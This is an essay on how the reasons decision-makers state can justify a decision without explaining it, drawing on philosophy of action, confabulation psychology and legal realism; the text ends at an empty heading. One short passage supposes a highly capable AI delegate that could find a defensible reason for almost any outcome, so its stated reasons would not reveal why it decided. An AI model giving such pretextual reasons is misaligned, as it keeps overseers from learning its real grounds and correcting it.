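# Justification and causal explanation in the reasons powerful decision-makers give

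## Reasons that defend a decision and reasons that explain it

People who hold power over others often have to give reasons for their decisions. Judges write opinions, and employers who dismiss someone usually state a reason in the letter. Such a reason may justify the decision or explain what led the decision-maker to it, and readers tend to assume that it does both. Philosophers of action, legal theorists and psychologists have all studied how a reason can do one without the other, mostly using different terms.

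Suppose a licensing board requires a safety report with every application, and its rules make a missing report an adequate ground for refusal. One applicant has not included the report. The chair, who decides the case, knows this, and his refusal notice correctly says the report is missing. But he refused her because she had criticised the board in a newspaper some months earlier, not because of the missing report. When other applicants forget the report, he writes and asks them to send it.

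### The kinds of reason

Philosophers commonly distinguish normative, motivating and explanatory reasons, a classification that Maria Alvarez sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*. A normative reason, or *justifying reason*, is a consideration that counts in favour of a decision, whether or not it moved the decision-maker. A motivating reason, or *operative reason*, is a consideration that moved the decision-maker. In the chair's case, the missing report was a justifying reason, and the operative reason was that the applicant had criticised the board. The *stated reason* is the one the decision-maker gives to others, and it may or may not also be justifying or operative.

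Jonathan Dancy, whom Alvarez quotes, warns against treating reasons that defend a decision and reasons that explain it as different sorts of thing. He holds that people use one notion of a reason to answer two questions: what counts in favor of the act and what motivated the agent. A single consideration can answer both. In Alvarez's example, a government taxes sugary drinks. It may do so because the tax will reduce child obesity, which is also a good reason for the tax. Or it may do so wholly or partly because certain ministers hold shares in a maker of low-sugar drinks and stand to profit, though reducing obesity would still be an equally good reason for the tax.

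A justifying reason counts in favour of a decision to some extent (philosophers say *pro tanto*), but something else may outweigh it. For example, the applicant may have filed the same report with the board a month before. To call a decision *defensible* is to make the stronger claim that the reasons against it do not outweigh the reasons for it.

A *causal explanation* is an account of how the decision-maker actually reached the decision. It includes operative reasons and also causes that the decision-maker did not treat as reasons. Alvarez gives the example of Othello, whose jealousy helps to explain why he kills Desdemona, although his reason for killing her is her supposed infidelity. Similarly, a full account of the chair's refusal might mention causes he did not weigh, such as his vanity or the colleague who left the article on his desk that morning.

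Suppose the chair was mistaken and another woman of the same name wrote the article. Philosophers dispute whether a falsehood can be his reason or only an "apparent" one, but most agree, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that something that never happened cannot explain what he did. The explanation has to cite the fact that he believed she wrote it. An investigator who wants to explain the refusal must therefore find out what was in the chair's mind, while one who wants to know whether it was defensible can start with the file.

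Even the file may not be enough for that. If nobody at the board had noticed the gap until its lawyers went looking, objectivists would say that the gap favoured refusal all along, and perspectivists would answer that a person's reasons depend partly on what they believe. Alvarez distinguishes whether an act is justified from whether the agent is justified in doing it. This distinction seems right for the chair, since the file can justify the refusal even if he was wrong to make it as he did.

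### Having a reason and acting on it

The chair could have had a good reason, known that he had it, and done what it recommended without acting on it. Davidson gives the standard argument for this in a 1963 paper, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). On his account, an agent's reason consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind (a desire, a principle, a sense of duty) and a belief that this action is of that kind. The chair has two such pairs. He thinks that the board should turn away incomplete applications, and believes that this refusal does so. He also wants to punish critics of the board, and believes that this refusal will punish one of them.

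Either pair makes the refusal intelligible from his point of view, but Davidson argued that only the pair that caused the action explains it. A person can have a reason and perform the action, he wrote, "and yet this reason not be the reason why he did it". Fitting the action into a pattern of beliefs and attitudes is therefore not enough to explain it, since both pairs fit. Many of Davidson's contemporaries thought that reasons could not be causes. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a later chapter on the dispute, gives him the main credit for overturning that consensus.

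Causation is not enough, however. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, points out that Davidson's paper offers only necessary conditions, and quotes a case that Davidson devised later. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused this, but he didn't choose to do it. Similarly, suppose a clerk puts incomplete files at the bottom of the pile, and the chair reaches them at six in the evening, in a foul temper, and refuses whatever is left. The missing report would then be a cause of the refusal without being anyone's reason for it. Davidson's account needs the reason to cause the action "in the right way", and it is hard to say what that means.

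### Discovery and justification

Lawyers mostly know this distinction as the one between the *context of discovery* and the *context of justification*, terms they took from the philosophy of science. Reichenbach (1938) used them in *Experience and Prediction* to separate the theory of knowledge from psychology. Actual thinking, he observed, is vague and skips steps. The philosopher replaces it with a "rational reconstruction", a chain of justifiable steps from the same starting point to the same conclusion. The difference is much like that between how a mathematician finds a theorem and how the mathematician presents it in print.

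Later writers often reduce this to two questions about any claim: how did someone come to accept it, and is it justified? Aufrecht (2018), in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*, argues that Reichenbach's own distinction was less tidy, because his reconstruction is still largely a description and has to correspond to what the scientist actually thought. It may preserve the scientist's errors, and criticising it is a further task. In the licence case, the chair's notice counts as a justification if that requires only that a good argument exists, but it fails as a reconstruction in Reichenbach's sense because the missing report played no part in the thinking that led to the refusal.

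Richard Wasserstrom brought the terms "discovery" and "justification" into legal theory in 1961 to settle a dispute between formalists, who described judging as deduction from rules, and American legal realists, who replied that judges begin with a hunch and write the deduction afterwards. Wasserstrom argued that the realists were describing discovery and the formalists justification. Anderson (1992), in *"Discovery" in Judicial Decision-Making*, retells Wasserstrom's best-known illustration, in which a scientist writes 1,000 possible chemical combinations on slips of paper, draws one from a hat, and announces that it is a vaccine against cancer. The method of selection is absurd, but testing will still show whether the vaccine works. On this view, a judicial opinion reports the test of a decision, not how the judge reached it. Neil MacCormick likewise distinguished in 1978 between what prompts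 a judge to favour one side and whether good justifying reasons support that side.

Martin Golding went further. He thought it unfortunate if a judge did not sincerely hold the reasons in the opinion, but irrelevant to whether the decision was justifiable, as Oldfather (2008) reports in *Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function*. Joseph Raz reached a related position about norms in general, which Silveira (2014), in *Discovery and Justification of Judicial Decisions*, summarises as a preference for conformity over compliance. On this view, people need only do what the norm prescribes, even if by chance, and by that standard the board did nothing wrong.

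This argument relies heavily on the vaccine story, which proves less than it seems to. The scientist's method does no harm because someone later runs a trial that can fail. In Silveira's example, which has no such step, someone who concludes from a coin toss that it is raining may be right but has no justification for the belief. He thinks lawyers make the same mistake when they treat accordance with the law as enough to justify a decision. So it matters whether anyone at the board tested the refusal against the rules and would have dropped it had it failed. A judge who starts from a hunch and keeps it only because the argument holds up is in a fairly good position, because her justifying reason partly explains her decision, even though she found it after the hunch. The chair never tested his refusal this way, since he does not treat a missing report as a ground for refusal when anyone else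 forgets it.

Oldfather adds two objections. The first is that a legal argument is a weaker test than a clinical trial, because an opinion can pass it while masking an improper motive when the accepted materials support more than one outcome. Second, he thinks Wasserstrom and Golding take too narrow a view of what a court decides, since people other than the parties care more about the rationale than about who won. For example, the board's next applicant will read the refusal and make sure to enclose a safety report. But if she has also written to the newspapers, she will not learn from the notice what her real difficulty is.

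### Four versions of the licence case

Whether a decision is defensible and whether the stated reason was operative are independent questions, so there are four combinations.

| | Stated reason was operative | Stated reason was not operative |
|---|---|---|
| Decision defensible | The report is missing. The chair refuses every incomplete file and tells the applicant so. | The report is missing. The chair refuses because of the newspaper article and cites the report. |
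| Decision not defensible | The report is in the file. The chair refuses because of the article and tells the applicant so. | The report is in the file. The chair refuses because of the article and claims that the report is missing. |

A *reviewer*, meaning the court, official or citizen who assesses the stated reasons, can tell the bottom row from the top using only the notice and the file. In the bottom left case, the chair reveals the problem himself, and in the bottom right, the reviewer can find it in the report on file. But the two notices in the top row could match word for word, and so could the files, so the reviewer can't tell those two cases apart without other evidence, such as what happened to other applicants.

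One variation fits the table badly. Suppose the report is missing and the chair honestly tells the applicant that he is refusing her because of the article. The decision is defensible and the stated reason is operative, so the case belongs in the top left, but the reason he gave does not defend the decision.

A superhuman delegate is an AI system that is far more capable than people and that people have authorized to make decisions. Such a system could presumably find a defensible reason for a great many outcomes, so the quality of its stated reasons would be poor evidence of why it made a decision.

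### The counterfactual test and where it fails

The obvious way to find the operative reason is to ask whether the decision would have been different if one factor had changed and nothing else had. This *counterfactual test* follows naturally from Davidson's view, since causes usually make a difference to their effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies it to Othello, who would not have killed Desdemona if he had not believed her unfaithful, however much he cared about his honour. In the licence case, the criticism made the difference, because without the newspaper article the applicant would have received a polite letter asking for her report.

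The results are less clear once the chair's habits vary a little.

| How the chair decides | No article, report missing | Article, report enclosed | No article, report enclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| He refuses critics, whatever is in the file | Grants | Refuses | Grants |
| He refuses critics, but only when the file gives him cover | Grants | Grants | Grants |
| He refuses critics, and he also refuses incomplete files | Refuses | Refuses | Grants |

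In the middle row, the test picks out too much, because a factor can pass it merely by providing an opportunity. The missing report made a difference, since the chair would not have dared to refuse if the report had not been missing. But its absence made the refusal safe for him and was no part of what he had against her.

The bottom row is the well-known failure case that philosophers call *overdetermination*, in which two sufficient reasons are present at once. The chair still refuses if only the article is taken away or only the report is supplied, so neither factor makes a difference by itself, even though something plainly moved him. Removing both reasons does change the outcome, but this shows only that the pair mattered.

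At least three histories would produce that same row. The chair may have weighed both considerations, as one of Alvarez's characters does when he hoovers early in the morning both because there will be no time later and because it will annoy a neighbour. He may have refused because of the article without opening the file, so that the gap was only a backup reason and played no part. Or he may have opened the file first and refused at once, without his grudge playing any part. The counterfactuals in the table are the same for all three histories, even though the operative reasons differ. Telling the histories apart takes evidence about the sequence of events, such as who opened what and when, and often there is none. Employment law has had to develop rules for such *mixed motives*, in which a permitted and a forbidden reason both moved the decision-maker.

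### Ways of misstating the operative reason

When a stated reason is not the operative one, several things may have gone wrong. *Pretext* is stating a reason in order to hide the operative one. *Insincerity* is stating a reason that one does not believe, or does not believe supports the decision. *Lack of candour* is withholding something that influenced the decision, even if everything one says is true. *Rationalisation* is constructing reasons to justify a decision already made on other grounds, as the chair would have done had he refused first and then searched the file for something to cite. (Davidson uses the word neutrally, for any explanation that gives the agent's reason.) *Confabulation* is giving a false account of why one chose while believing it to be true.

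These can overlap, but one can also occur without another, sometimes unexpectedly. The chair's notice is a pretext and lacks candour, but it is not insincere in the sense just defined, because he does believe that the report is missing and that a missing report supports refusal. Making him swear that he believed every word of it would therefore not expose the pretext. If in a year's time he honestly remembers the missing report as what decided him, he will be confabulating, and asking him will not reveal why he refused.

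## Sincere reasons that misstate the causes of a choice

Some psychologists think that people who honestly explain a choice are often guessing at its cause, although most people assume they are describing something they observed in their own minds. In the psychologists' account, a person draws on common beliefs about why people do such things to find a cause that would make sense of the choice, and experiences the result as something they simply know. The guess may be right, but when it is wrong, the person is confabulating.

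The best-known case for this view is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), which reviews earlier experiments and adds several small ones.

### Stockings, detergents and a job applicant

In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, 52 passers-by took part in what they thought was a consumer survey and said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. All four pairs were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When the interviewer asked directly whether position might have affected them, nearly everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance. Nisbett and Wilson attribute this to people's ideas about what makes stockings good, which include knit and sheerness but not position on a table.

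In another study, researchers had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later asked them to name, for example, a detergent. Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs raised the average share of students who gave the target word (here "Tide") from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

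Those figures also limit what the study can prove. Since 10% of students gave the target word without a cue, roughly half of those who gave it after a cue would presumably have done so anyway. "My mother uses Tide" may be an accurate explanation for some of them, but nobody can tell which ones. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that their participants may often have been right that something else mattered more.

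Their main argument compares people's explanations of their own judgments with outsiders' guesses. In an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, women read a long application file for a counselling job at a crisis centre. The files varied in whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic credentials, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident. Some readers also expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each factor had influenced each rating. Other women, who saw no file, read a short description and guessed how each factor would influence their own ratings.

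| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with the factors' actual effects | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |
| Sympathy towards clients | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |

The outsiders' guesses about intelligence correlated .98 with the actual effects, so they did at least as well as the readers. People share fairly clear ideas about what shows intelligence, and both groups could answer correctly by relying on them. On the other three ratings, both groups were wrong in much the same way. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that even a very accurate report is no evidence of self-knowledge unless it is more accurate than an informed outsider's guess. Each correlation covers only five factors, so the exact values deserve little weight, but the standard is useful. A refusal letter that cites what anyone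 would expect a licensing board to care about may well be true, but its plausibility doesn't show that the writer had any special knowledge of what influenced his decision.

### Objections to the inference

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had not defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report on. They reanalysed the job-applicant data with statistics they considered more suitable and found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own thinking. They also objected that the experiments hid from participants what they were supposed to notice. Each shopper saw only one table of stockings, so she could not run the counterfactual test on her own choice. The effect of position appears only in the combined choices of many shoppers.

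Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, called Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective. They also argued that the data are undermined by an analysis of *demand characteristics*, the cues that tell participants what an experimenter expects of them. Nisbett and Wilson had conceded part of this point, acknowledging that a shopper might deny the effect of position just to avoid looking silly.

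*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) returns to the stocking study and objects that sceptics have confused the psychological causes of a decision process with the process itself. Suppose a shopper looked longest at the last pair and so believed that its knit was finer. Her belief about the stockings would be false, but it would be what moved her, so in giving it she would be stating her operative reason. The position of the stockings would belong only to the causal explanation. On this reading, her account is incomplete but not confabulated. Nisbett and Wilson do not know why the position effect occurs, so their study can't rule this out. The same might be true of an official who prefers the last candidate of the day because she seemed the most articulate.

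Another of their experiments is harder to explain away in this way. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and behaved warmly in one version and coldly in the other. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both, but most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. These students insisted that their dislike of his accent and mannerisms had lowered their opinion of him, but the experiment indicates that their low opinion of him caused the dislike. An interviewer who already dislikes a candidate could just as sincerely write that the candidate's manner counted against him.

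Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can report fairly well what they are attending to while they work on a task, for example by thinking aloud. Their reports are less accurate when someone asks afterwards why they did it, because the question may call for information they never attended to, in which case they infer an answer. The later debate overstated how much this contradicts Nisbett and Wilson, who also accept that people know what they were attending to and what they intended, and who expect explanations to become more stereotyped as time passes. Both accounts suggest that notes an official makes while reading a file are better evidence of her reasons than a letter she drafts a month later. Her notes would still omit anything she failed to notice, such as how much worse the file looked because she had just read an excellent one.

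### Split-brain patients

The clearest examples of confabulation come from people who had the main connection between their brain hemispheres cut to treat severe epilepsy. In these patients, each hemisphere receives information from the opposite side of the visual field, and usually only the left can speak. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described the most famous case in *The Integrated Mind* (1978). They showed a patient's left hemisphere a chicken claw and his right hemisphere a snow scene, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. When asked why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

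The snow scene was the obvious reason the patient chose the shovel, but his speaking hemisphere had apparently not seen it. He made up an explanation from what he could see instead of saying he didn't know, and he seems to have offered it as plain fact. Gazzaniga later proposed that everyone's left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that constantly produces explanations in this way.

That generalisation goes well beyond the case. Researchers have tested only a small number of such patients, all with a history of serious epilepsy. They also dispute how completely the operation stops the hemispheres sharing information. Yair Pinto and colleagues (2017) tested two patients who could report objects anywhere in the visual field, in speech or with either hand. Even if the original interpretation is right, the patient had to explain a choice whose cause had never reached the part of his brain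 that was speaking. An official who refuses a licence may have much better information about her own decision. The case shows that a fluent and sincere explanation can be invented, but not how often people invent explanations in ordinary circumstances.

### Choice blindness

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues devised a way to catch ordinary people giving sincere reasons that misstate the causes of their choices. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), they showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. In three of the fifteen rounds, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

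Participants noticed 13% of the photograph swaps at the time, and no more than 26% when swaps they identified in later interviews are included. The rest of the time, they explained a choice they had not made. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found them as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Some participants cited a feature that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had picked the blonde woman. That feature cannot have been an operative reason for the original choice. Others revealed their original reason, for instance by praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were now holding. Some answers were too general to fit one face more than the other.

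In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) present the method as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's work, which they thought everybody cited but nobody was pursuing. The method avoids one of the older work's main weaknesses, because the experimenter knows what each individual chose and doesn't have to infer an error from group behaviour.

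Researchers disagree about how often people really miss the swap. A computerised replication in Singapore, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, found that participants noticed 16.9% of swaps at the time, close to the original figure. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, which tested choices like those eyewitnesses make, found a similar immediate rate of 18.9%, but the rate rose to 60.9% when swaps that participants pointed out later were included. Either the later questions prompted some people to reconsider, or many had noticed at the time and said nothing.

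Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) argue in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* that participants noticed swaps but kept quiet about them. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, and reported 56% of the swaps as they happened when the picture they had chosen was replaced with another. Afterwards they correctly identified more than four in five of the swaps they had not reported. Their pupils had also widened at unreported swaps, as pupils do when people are surprised. Of the ten participants who had reported no swaps, nine said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had gone along and given reasons for the picture in front of them. If those eight remembered correctly, they knew they had not chosen the picture, so their explanations were harmlessly insincere rather than confabulated.

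The second experiment, with 23 people and black-and-white faces like those in the original study, supports a weaker conclusion. Participants later identified only 20 of the 68 swaps they had not reported. Some may have noticed a swap and then forgotten which faces it involved, since unfamiliar faces are hard to remember. Their pupils also widened at the swaps they did not identify, but this could have been a reaction to something they did not consciously notice. People therefore seem to have noticed most of the unreported swaps of colour photographs and an uncertain share of the unreported swaps of faces.

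In a preliminary online experiment, Vogel, Johansson and colleagues told participants to look out for false outcomes, and some still accepted choices they had not made (*Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks*). Politeness does not easily explain this. But Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) found in three experiments that people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed less reliable (*Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*). People apparently defer to a record of their own choice when they have no reason to doubt the person presenting it. Officials also have to explain decisions from records, and someone who signs several hundred refusals a year could easily defend one that a colleague had entered under her name by mistake.

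### Moral dumbfounding

Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues reported a different kind of evidence in an unpublished manuscript, *Moral Dumbfounding* (2000). They told students about a brother and sister who have sex once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students said this was wrong and gave reasons, such as the danger of a deformed child or emotional damage. When the interviewer pointed out that the story excluded these harms, many students gave up one reason after another without changing their verdict. Some ended up saying they couldn't explain why it was wrong but just knew that it was.

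Haidt took this to mean that an intuition had produced the verdict and that the students had searched for reasons afterwards. If the danger of a deformed child had moved them, removing it should have weakened their condemnation. But their verdict may have had more than one sufficient cause, or they may not have believed the interviewer. Edward Royzman and colleagues made the second objection in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015). They found that many participants did not accept that the siblings would come to no harm, and that very few remained dumbfounded once the researchers took this into account. On their reading, the students had a reason all along, and the interviewer had wrongly ruled it out.

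Cillian McHugh and colleagues have since defended a more modest version of the effect. They again found people who condemned an act while admitting they had no reason. In 2020 they argued that people who endorse a harm-based reason often don't apply it consistently to other cases. The licensing chair was similarly inconsistent about missing reports. Such inconsistency could mean that the speaker is insincere or that he is mistaken about himself.

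### What the reasons are for

It is odd that people explain their choices so readily if they are often wrong about what caused them. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber propose, in a 2011 article and in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), that the ability to produce reasons evolved mainly for use on other people. Reasons let people justify themselves and persuade others, and let their audience judge whether to trust them. On this theory, people should be biased and rather lazy when they produce reasons for their own side, and more demanding when they assess someone else's. Emmanuel Trouche, working with Mercier, Johansson and Hall, tested this in 2016 by giving people their own earlier arguments about reasoning problems as if another participant had written them. Of those who didn't recognize the argument as their own, more than half rejected it.

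The theory implies that officials will give reasons their readers are likely to accept. It predicts that a refusal sent to a specialist tribunal will differ from one sent only to the applicant, even if the same thing moved the official in both cases. It also gives some reason for optimism about review, because a critical reader may reject weak arguments that satisfied the writer. But that reader is selecting for reasons that justify the decision well, whether or not the official acted on them.

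Fiery Cushman, in *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020), suggests that rationalisation can be useful even without an audience. Much behaviour comes from instinct, habit and social norms, which may reflect useful information that the person has never put into words. By asking what beliefs and desires would have made an action sensible, and then adopting them, people can extract some of that information and reason with it later. The rationalisation may still be useful even though it misstates what caused the action. Suppose an experienced fire inspector refuses a certificate because a building feels wrong to her, and afterwards writes that the exits were badly marked. If she was reacting partly to badly marked exits, as her experience had taught her to, she has learned something and may check the exits first next time.

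This predicts that a reason that played no part in one decision can influence later ones, and a reviewer could look for that in an official's subsequent files. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* offers limited support. After participants explained a choice, their preferences shifted towards the face they believed they had chosen, but the shift lasted minutes and was gone when the researchers tested them days or weeks later. Cushman's account also assumes that the original behaviour contained something worth learning. If the inspector was reacting to the owner's accent, she would learn nothing about fire safety from her remark about the exits, but she would gain a respectable ground for refusing similar owners in future.

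### Honest and expert decision-makers

Neither theory describes reason-giving as mainly a way to record causes, so a rule that officials must give their reasons honestly can't by itself produce a causal explanation. The rule can remove deliberate pretexts, which is valuable, but a chair who has come to believe his own letter already complies with it. A causal explanation requires evidence that doesn't depend on his self-knowledge.

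The evidence that professionals understand the causes of their choices better than shoppers do is limited and rather old. Nisbett and Wilson discuss a 1971 review by Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein of studies that mostly used clinical psychologists and stockbrokers. The experts diagnosed patients from personality-test scores or assessed shares from financial indicators, then said how much weight they had given each item. Researchers compared these answers with weights they had estimated statistically from the judgments. Every study that allowed the comparison found serious discrepancies, though almost all found at least some correspondence.

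That makes the experts more accurate than most of the participants in Nisbett and Wilson's own experiments, but they may only have been remembering their training. A clinician learns which scores indicate severe illness, and could list the proper weights before seeing a patient. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed, as a control, asking experts for their weights in advance, or for the weights a colleague would use, and checking whether the experts' reports about their own judgments predict those judgments any better. They expected little or no improvement. They also expected university admissions officers to be reasonably accurate about their own decisions, for the same reason, but did not test any.

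Training probably makes stated reasons more accurate, at least where the rules are explicit and the expert gets regular feedback on whether she is following them. But if she gives her reasons by recalling the rules, she will cite the same rules just as sincerely when she departs from them. Her reports could then be right in most cases and wrong in the few that lead to a complaint. The choice-blindness and stocking experiments can't show how often this happens, because they involved members of the public making quick choices with little at stake. Experiments on judges, which change one fact in a case and compare the outcomes with the written reasons, are more relevant.

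## The legal realist claim that opinions rationalise

Almost fifty years before Nisbett and Wilson published their review, a group of American lawyers known as the legal realists argued that judicial opinions are poor accounts of how judges decide. They thought that a judge often settles on an outcome first and then looks for legal reasons to support it. William Hammond had expressed a similar idea in 1881, before the movement began. He wrote that the authorities in an opinion often had very little to do with the decision, and that the judge might have looked them up afterwards. The realist Jerome Frank later cited Hammond as a believer in fixed legal principles. Tumonis (2012), in *Legal Realism & Judicial Decision-Making*, quotes Hammond's passage as evidence that even supposed opponents of realism held realist views.

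### The hunch in Hutcheson, Frank and Llewellyn

Joseph Hutcheson, a federal trial judge in Texas, gave the best-known description in *The Judgment Intuitive* (1929). He decided easy cases more or less by rule of thumb. In difficult cases, he reviewed all the material, thought about it and waited for a hunch, an "intuitive flash of understanding". He looked for legal categories to support the result only after the hunch came. He called the opinion an "apologia" for the judgment.

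One of Hutcheson's examples is a collision between two ships. Each crew swore to its own version, and he did not trust himself to spot a liar. He repeatedly replayed in his mind the scene the witnesses had described until he had a hunch about how the details fitted together. Then he rearranged the scene to match and checked that it worked. In a patent dispute, he waited to see whether the device would strike him as a real invention, and it did. He said the result pleased the lawyer who believed in hunches, while the legal language of the opinion pleased the lawyer who didn't.

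In both examples the hunch is a trained response to the facts. Hutcheson had come to admire lawyers who had sharpened their intuition with a "trained and cultivated imagination". *Skilful legal judgment and varieties of intuition* (Ralli, 2025) likewise treats intuition as a skill that directs a lawyer's attention. If that is right, experienced judges should tend to have similar hunches about the same file.

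Frank was a practising lawyer when he published *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930). He accepted Hutcheson's description as roughly true of all judges but drew the more unsettling conclusion that if hunches decide cases, whatever produces the hunches makes the law. Legal rules and a judge's political and economic views are among the sources of hunches, but Frank thought the most important sources were often peculiar to the individual. A judge might have feelings about blonde women, men with beards, Southerners or plumbers. A witness's cough might stir a memory that affected how the judge heard the testimony.

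His statistical evidence came from New York magistrates between 1914 and 1916. One magistrate discharged only one of 546 people charged with intoxication, while another found 531 of 673 not guilty. If they saw similar defendants, the outcome depended heavily on which magistrate heard the case. But the figures don't show that beards or coughs affected the decisions, since one magistrate may have demanded more proof of drunkenness than the other.

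Karl Llewellyn also read opinions as arguments that judges construct after deciding, but he expected to find more order behind them. In a later preface, Frank called Llewellyn a "rule skeptic", who hoped to discover the "real rules" that courts follow behind the "paper rules" in their opinions. Frank called himself a "fact skeptic", because he thought nobody could foresee which witnesses a trial judge would believe. Llewellyn's project makes sense only if judges respond to similar cases in similar ways. In *The Common Law Tradition* (1960) he argued that appeal court judges largely do, partly because they share a legal training, decide in groups and work from a fixed record. Julius Cohen, reviewing the book, called it an attack on "pseudo-realists" whose cynicism threatened the profession. Llewellyn also insisted that legal rules often guide judges, according to a review of his *The Theory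 of Rules* in the online journal Jotwell. He thought scholars missed this because they concentrated on cases that reach appeal.

Giving several judges the same file would help to show whether Frank or Llewellyn was nearer the truth, since judges should share the responses they learned in training but not their purely personal ones. But agreement would not prove skill, because people with the same background can also share a prejudice.

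### Three separate claims

Summaries of realism often combine several claims. Tumonis, for example, gives as a single thesis that judges prefer an outcome before they turn to the rules and that they usually base this preference on non-legal grounds, such as ideology or the identity of the parties. It helps to separate three claims:

- *Timing*: the judge reaches the conclusion before the reasons.
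- *No influence*: the reasons in the opinion played no part in causing the decision.
- *Forbidden cause*: the decision was caused by something the law forbids a judge to take into account, such as a party's race.

Reasons that a judge writes down after deciding may still have influenced the decision. Appeal court judges nearly always vote before one of them writes the reasons, but by the time they vote, they have read briefs full of legal arguments. Hutcheson too had read the authorities before he waited for his hunch. A statute he read on Monday could have produced a hunch on Thursday, even if he didn't work out how it applied until he began writing on Friday. Anderson concludes that legal syllogisms and the requirements of coherence and consistency play a part while a judge is searching for a decision.

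Reasons can also influence a decision when the judge looks for them and finds none. Frank himself says that someone who can't find acceptable arguments for a conclusion will drop it and seek another, unless he is "arbitrary or mad". Frank adds in a footnote that judges use legal rules to check their hunches and sometimes get hunches from them. He also quotes a letter in which James Kent, a New York judge of a century earlier, describes first seeing "where justice lay" and then searching the authorities. Kent nearly always found principles that suited him, but occasionally a technical rule got in his way.

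Even if the published reasons had some influence, they may not have been operative. A judge may need a legal ground without being moved by it, like the licensing chair who refuses critics only when the file contains a ground he can cite.

A decision can have a permissible cause even if the published reasons had no influence on it. Hammond supposed that judges decided on the "general equities of the case", meaning what was fair between the parties. Hutcheson's hunch in the patent dispute was about whether the device was an invention, which was the question the law required him to decide. A judge may leave a cause out of her opinion because it is hard to put into words.

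A forbidden cause can even operate through a reason that the judge states truthfully. Suppose a judge disbelieves a witness because of his accent and writes that he was not credible. His lack of credibility is her operative reason, and she has reported it honestly. The accent belongs only to the causal explanation, and she may not know that it had any effect.

### The argument that opinions are rationalisations

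The realists did not all argue in the same way, but a fairly strong version of their case runs as follows:

1. In a difficult case, the judge reaches a conclusion before working out the reasons she will publish.
2. The accepted legal materials would have supported the opposite conclusion about equally well.
3. Those materials therefore did not move her to decide as she did, and something else did.
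4. She leaves this other factor out of the opinion.
5. The opinion is therefore a rationalisation.

Step 1 is plausible if it covers only difficult cases. Frank went further and thought judges work backwards in most cases, though from tentative conclusions. Richard Posner, who had been a federal appeals judge for thirty years when he wrote *Judicial Opinions and Appellate Advocacy in Federal Courts* (2013), disagrees. He thinks judges can settle most federal appeals by straightforwardly applying known law, and that they generally prefer to do so because it takes less effort. The realist argument would then apply only to a minority of cases, though Posner considers these the most important.

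Step 2 asserts that the law is indeterminate, and how often that is true is a separate question. But even where it is true, step 3 does not follow. Two precedents may point in opposite directions, and one of them may still persuade the judge. If a colleague could have written a respectable opinion for the other side, the legal materials did not force the judge's decision, but they may still have led her to it.

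Step 3 therefore needs separate evidence of what led judges to their decisions. Frank's most interesting example is Professor Tulin's study of cases in which drunk drivers ran people over. In Georgia, where the penalty for reckless driving was mild, courts held that recklessness could count as intent, and so convicted drivers of assault with intent to kill. In Iowa, where the penalty for reckless driving was much stiffer, courts required actual intent to kill. Drivers in the two states ended up with much the same punishment. Frank concluded that the judges had started from the punishment they wanted and interpreted the crime to fit.

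The comparison resembles a counterfactual test, because the available penalty varies while the driver's conduct stays the same, but the states may have differed in other ways. Georgia's judges might also have reasoned that legislators who set so light a penalty for reckless driving can't have meant it to cover serious injuries, which would be an ordinary argument about a statute's meaning. If Frank was right, the judges wanted adequate punishment, a very different motive from a dislike of beards. Many lawyers would still object to defining a crime by the sentence one hopes to impose.

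Step 4 is easier to accept. Frank complained that opinions contain nothing like a description of the judging process, and Posner says that judges tend not to be candid about it, partly to deflect criticism. A judge who omits the value judgment that decided the case has left out the reason that moved her. But if she omits only the order in which her thoughts occurred to her, her published reasons may still be the ones that moved her, in which case the opinion is not a rationalisation.

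### Whether the origin of a decision matters

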